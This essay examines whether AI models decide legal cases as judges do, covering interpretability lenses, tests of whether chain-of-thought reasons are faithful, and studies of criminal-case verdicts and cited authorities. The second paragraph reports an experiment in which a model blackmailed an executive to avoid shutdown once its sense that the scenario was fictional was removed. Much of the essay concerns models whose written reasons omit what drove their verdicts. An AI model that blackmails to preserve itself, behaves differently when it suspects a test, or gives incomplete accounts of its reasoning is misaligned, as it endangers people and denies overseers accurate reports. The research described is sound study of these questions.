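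None of the fourteen tasks in the main ablation experiment was about applying legal rules. The closest was probably MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that includes some law questions, and removing the J-space patterns hardly changed the model's score on it. The workspace finding is therefore evidence that people and models make information available for reasoning in broadly similar ways, but not that they decide legal cases by the same steps. The basic lens also handles only concepts expressed as a single token, which excludes many legal ones, such as "continuous residence" or "principal place of business".

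The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5's J-space when the model read a scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 after Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for such words. Legal vignettes are invented too, so a model might decide them differently from real disputes if it represents them as tests.

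The restaurant cases would suit this method because short, common words can name the relevant concepts. While a model reads about Derek's well-trained guide dog, researchers could check whether a word such as "quiet" appears in the J-space and replace it with "noisy". The swap should make the model more likely to say that Derek broke the rule if its verdict depends on the purpose of the ban. If the model is recalling a published answer about guide dogs, the swap should make little difference.

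## Whether written reasons reflect how the verdict was reached

Few lawyers will ever inspect a model's internal features, but anyone can read the reasons it writes. Courts rely on written reasons too. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes them as a hallmark of judging, although many decisions come without any. They are meant partly to limit judges' discretion, since a judge who must write reasons, and knows that others will criticise them, should deliberate more and follow the law more strictly.

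Reasons also help people predict the next case, but only if they accurately describe how the judge decided. Suppose a court rules for Derek and explains that a quiet dog disturbs nobody. The owner of a quiet pet dog would then expect to win too, but may lose if the judge really decided out of sympathy for a blind man. Even a well-argued opinion is weak evidence of how the judge decided, because a skilled lawyer can often write one for either side.

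### Judges who decide first and justify afterwards

According to Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom*, people in the 19th century widely assumed that well-trained judges would reach the same verdict on the same facts and law. In 1931 the American legal scholar Jerome Frank asked, "Are judges human?" Legal realists like Frank suspected that judges often decide by what seems fair on the facts and find the legal reasons afterwards.

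The war-crimes appeal supports this suspicion. Spamann and Klöhn found a gap of 45 percentage points between the two defendants, although no judge's reasons mentioned the defendant's character. If that is the true gap, at least 45% of the judges would have decided differently had they read about the other defendant, though the experiment can't identify which ones.

The judges may not have known that the defendant influenced them, or they may have known and left it out because an opinion is supposed to give legal grounds. Writing the opinion can also change the decision. Judges sometimes complain that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't find respectable reasons for the result they had in mind. So writing an opinion may rule out some results even when the opinion is a poor record of how the judge reached the final decision.

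### What people know about their own judgments

Nisbett and Wilson's influential review of psychological experiments, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), argued that people often can't report accurately on what influenced them. In one of these experiments, by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had chosen freely to do so shifted their opinions towards the essay's position. But when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

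Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people don't observe the process that produces their responses, so they infer a plausible cause and report that. Their reports are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A precedent is a plausible cause of a legal decision, unlike a defendant's likeable character, so the judges whose opinions Spamann and Klöhn collected might have been completely honest.

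Critics replied that people do know some of the causes of their judgments, and that psychologists should study when this is the case. Some also consider what people say while working on a problem more useful as data than explanations they give after a decision.

An explanation that a model writes after its verdict can't have influenced the verdict. A chain of thought is written before the verdict, so it can be one of the causes, but it may omit others.

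### How researchers test a model's reasons

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the answer changes as the stated reasons imply. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the common methods. Suppose a model writes, "The rule is there to prevent noise. Derek's dog is quiet. So he didn't really break it," and gives a rating of 2.

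| Test | Example of the change | Sign of unfaithful reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Early answer | Stop the model after its first sentence and ask for the rating | The rating is already 2 |
| Filler | Replace all three sentences with dots | The rating is still 2 |
| Added mistake | Change "quiet" to "noisy" and let the model continue | The rating stays at 2 |
| Paraphrase | Reword the first sentence and let the model continue | The rating changes |
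| Unlearning | Train the model to forget what guide dogs are like | The rating stays at 2 |
| Hidden cue | Add a note that a law professor would answer 6 | The rating becomes 6, but the reasons don't mention the professor |

These signs can mislead. A model that sticks to 2 after the change to "noisy" may have reread the vignette, noticed that the dog is well-trained and ignored the mistake. This careful reading would count as unfaithful. An early rating of 2 may only mean that the case was easy, and a judge who sees the answer at once can still explain it correctly.

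The hidden-cue test is the closest equivalent to the war-crimes experiment, because the researcher knows what the extra influence was and can check whether the reasons mention it. The other tests can miss an omission, since a verdict may depend on every sentence the model wrote and also on something it left out. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models seemed faithful but omitted key factors. It also reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so results from mathematics may not hold for law.

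### Internal features with and without written reasoning

Wang and colleagues' own test, from September 2026, looks inside the model. They had five open models answer each question twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought, and kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. A sparse autoencoder then listed the features active at the point where the model gave each answer. Wang and colleagues took the features active both times, removed them from the direct run and measured

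Δ*p* = *P*(answer before removal) − *P*(answer after removal).

They interpret a high Δ*p* as evidence of faithfulness, because the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the written reasoning. A value near zero may indicate that the reasoning was a rationalisation. The values are averages across each model's layers. LogiQA consists of logic puzzles, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy of science questions, and GSM8K of mathematics word problems.

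| Model | LogiQA | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Removing the shared features lowered the probability of Qwen3-8B's answer to a logic puzzle by 64 percentage points on average. Removing other features at random usually had a much smaller effect, but for Llama on ARC-Easy, one such removal lowered the probability by 20 points, more than half as much as removing the shared features did in that test.

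The differences between columns are hard to interpret because Δ*p* can't exceed the answer's original probability. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.30, Δ*p* can be at most 0.30. The low scores for mathematics may partly reflect direct answers that had low probability, rather than unfaithful reasoning.

A more basic problem with treating a high Δ*p* as a sign of faithfulness is that Δ*p* could be high even if the model's reasons were pure rationalisation. If a model settled on an answer at once and then wrote a justification for it, many of the same features would probably be active when it gave its answer as when it answered directly, because it made the same decision both times. Wang and colleagues say that they measure the reuse of features and haven't settled what faithfulness is. The test also excludes every question on which the reasoning changed the answer, which is where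 the written text most clearly mattered.

Some of their low-scoring examples do look like bad reasoning. When asked what a student should measure to find the best soil for a plant, Gemma-2-2B wrote "the type of soil", which wasn't an option. It then called the other options unrelated to the question but chose one of them anyway, the height of the plants. Δ*p* for this example was 0.18, well below the model's average for ARC-Easy.

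Features that mattered to an answer didn't always appear in the written reasoning, so an explanation that looks accurate can be incomplete. The different tests of faithfulness also hardly agreed. In a small comparison using Llama on LogiQA, Δ*p* correlated at only about 0.10 with the tests that change the written text and 0.25 with unlearning. Wang and colleagues expected this, because the tests measure different things. But readers can learn little from a claim that a model's legal reasons are "faithful" unless it specifies the test.

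### Which sentences moved the verdict in criminal cases

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried several of these methods on criminal cases in a five-day student project at the end of an AI safety research course. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 92 synthetic cases. In one, the police find 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's flat. Possessing more than 28 grams creates a presumption that he meant to sell it, which he can rebut. Brooks says he uses 3 or 4 grams a day and bought in bulk for a discount.

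The project adapted a method from *Thought Anchors*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. A thought anchor is a sentence with an unusually large effect on the rest of the reasoning and the final answer. To find one, the researcher replaces a sentence with another the model might have written, lets the model continue from there, and repeats this many times to see how often the verdict changes. JeaniceK and colleagues did this with a model with 70 billion weights, on the 18 cases where its verdicts were most divided. Replacing some sentences changed the results by 40% or more, while replacing others had little effect.

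In mathematics, the anchors were mostly sentences in which the model planned its approach or reconsidered a step, while in the criminal cases they mostly recalled facts. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that a legal verdict depends more on bringing many facts together than on following steps in order. That is plausible for a case like Brooks's, where the rule is simple and the evidence conflicts, but it might not hold for a tax calculation.

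The researchers used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to track how the verdict developed. After each sentence of the chain of thought, they inserted "VERDICT:" and compared the model's scores for "innocent" and "guilty". After the model wrote that the amount was over the threshold and that Brooks had drug paraphernalia, it leaned sharply towards guilty. After the next sentence, about his using the scale for a diet and the bags for food, it moved back to neutral. In some cases the leaning reversed late in the reasoning.

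JeaniceK and colleagues see this as a sign that, at least in some cases, the model genuinely deliberates rather than committing to a verdict early and then rationalising it. The written text does seem to affect the verdict. However, most of their analysis concerned cases they selected because the model's verdicts varied from run to run, and early commitment is least likely in those cases. Clear cases would be a better test for rationalisation. The method also can't detect influences the model never writes down, such as the defendant's name.

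They also trained probes to read the current leaning from the model's internal state, without inserting "VERDICT:". The best type predicted the right side for up to 95% of sentences in cases it hadn't seen, compared with 72% for a simple linear probe and 24% for the worst type. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that the failed probes predicted the same verdict nearly every time. If so, always predicting the opposite verdict would have been right about 76% of the time, which is better than the linear probe and at most about 19 points below the best type.

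Other parts of the project worked less well. The probes gave mixed to poor results on judgments outside law. The attention a sentence received correlated only weakly (0.23) with its effect on the verdict. The measures of importance tended to pick out different sentences, but JeaniceK and colleagues used different models for different measures, so they couldn't tell whether the methods or the models explained the difference. Because there were so few cases, all written by an LLM, the project is better evidence that these methods can be used on legal reasoning than of how models decide real cases.

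### Citing an authority without depending on it

Lawyers expect a verdict to depend on the statute or precedent cited for it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether this holds for AI models. They kept the facts of a case the same, replaced the named authority with an unrelated one, and read the developing verdict from the model's hidden states. They conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. The problem persisted in larger models and in their reconstruction of a model built for legal reasoning.

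This is a serious problem for anyone who uses citations to audit a model's decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignored the law. If someone replaced the robbery statute in a file with one on fishing licences, a competent judge would still recognise a robbery because she already knows the law. A model may also have learned the right rule and be citing the authority only as a label for it.

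A more revealing swap would use a relevant authority that requires the opposite result. The car accident case came close to this. Moving the lawsuit from Wyoming to South Dakota changed the applicable doctrine and the expected answer, and GPT-5's answers changed accordingly. Its verdicts in that dispute therefore depended on which court's doctrine applied, but this doesn't establish that its written reasons were accurate.

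### Textualist reasons in Study 3

Nunes and colleagues briefly examined the written reasoning behind models' verdicts on rules. For their third study, on reasoning effort, they ran each model three more times at each effort level and saved any reasoning it returned. They also sampled GPT-OSS's reasoning from the main experiment. They coded these texts and found that the models tended to reason from the rule's wording, even when the conduct violated only its purpose. Few of the texts mentioned purpose.

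But purpose affected the verdicts of every model in the main experiment. These findings suggest that the models' written reasons left out something that influenced their verdicts, much as the judges' reasons left out the defendant's character.

The evidence is thin, though, because Nunes and colleagues report this in a footnote, without counts, and some models returned their reasoning only occasionally. They also don't report which verdict followed which reasoning. If a model writes that a monkey isn't a dog and concludes that Bill didn't break the rule, its reasons fit its verdict. The suspicious cases would be those in which a model reasons only from the wording but concludes that Bill broke the rule, or that Derek didn't. Sorting the texts by verdict would show how common these cases are.

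In the original time-pressure experiment, the people who had to wait 15 seconds wrote a short justification for each answer. Researchers could code those justifications the same way to see whether people mention purpose more often than the models do.

### Whether unfaithful reasons would be human-like

A model whose written reasons omit what influenced its verdict resembles the judges in the war-crimes appeal. The omission is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't reason as people do, although it is a good reason not to rely on the model's explanation.

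In that appeal, GPT-4o's reasons may have been more accurate than the judges'. When it dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant, its reasons matched its decisions, which those facts didn't detectably affect.

Models and judges could also omit different influences from their written reasons, even if they omit equally many. A judge may be swayed by a likeable defendant, and a model by whether an answer is labelled A or B, or by a robbery victim's occupation, as SaulLM was. Even if both omit the same influence, the causes may differ. A judge may not notice her own sympathy, or may think it improper to mention, while a model may have learned from published opinions to leave such influences out.

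The research lacks an experiment in which judges and models decide the same case and write reasons, with the same irrelevant fact added for half of each group. Researchers would measure how much the fact changes each group's decisions and how often each group mentions it. They could run a model on both versions repeatedly, but a judge who has read one version can't read the other afresh, so they would have to compare separate groups of judges. The case of the blind man who was cruel to his guide dog could be used for a cheap first version with lay people. Some participants should decide without writing reasons, because having to write them may change the verdict.
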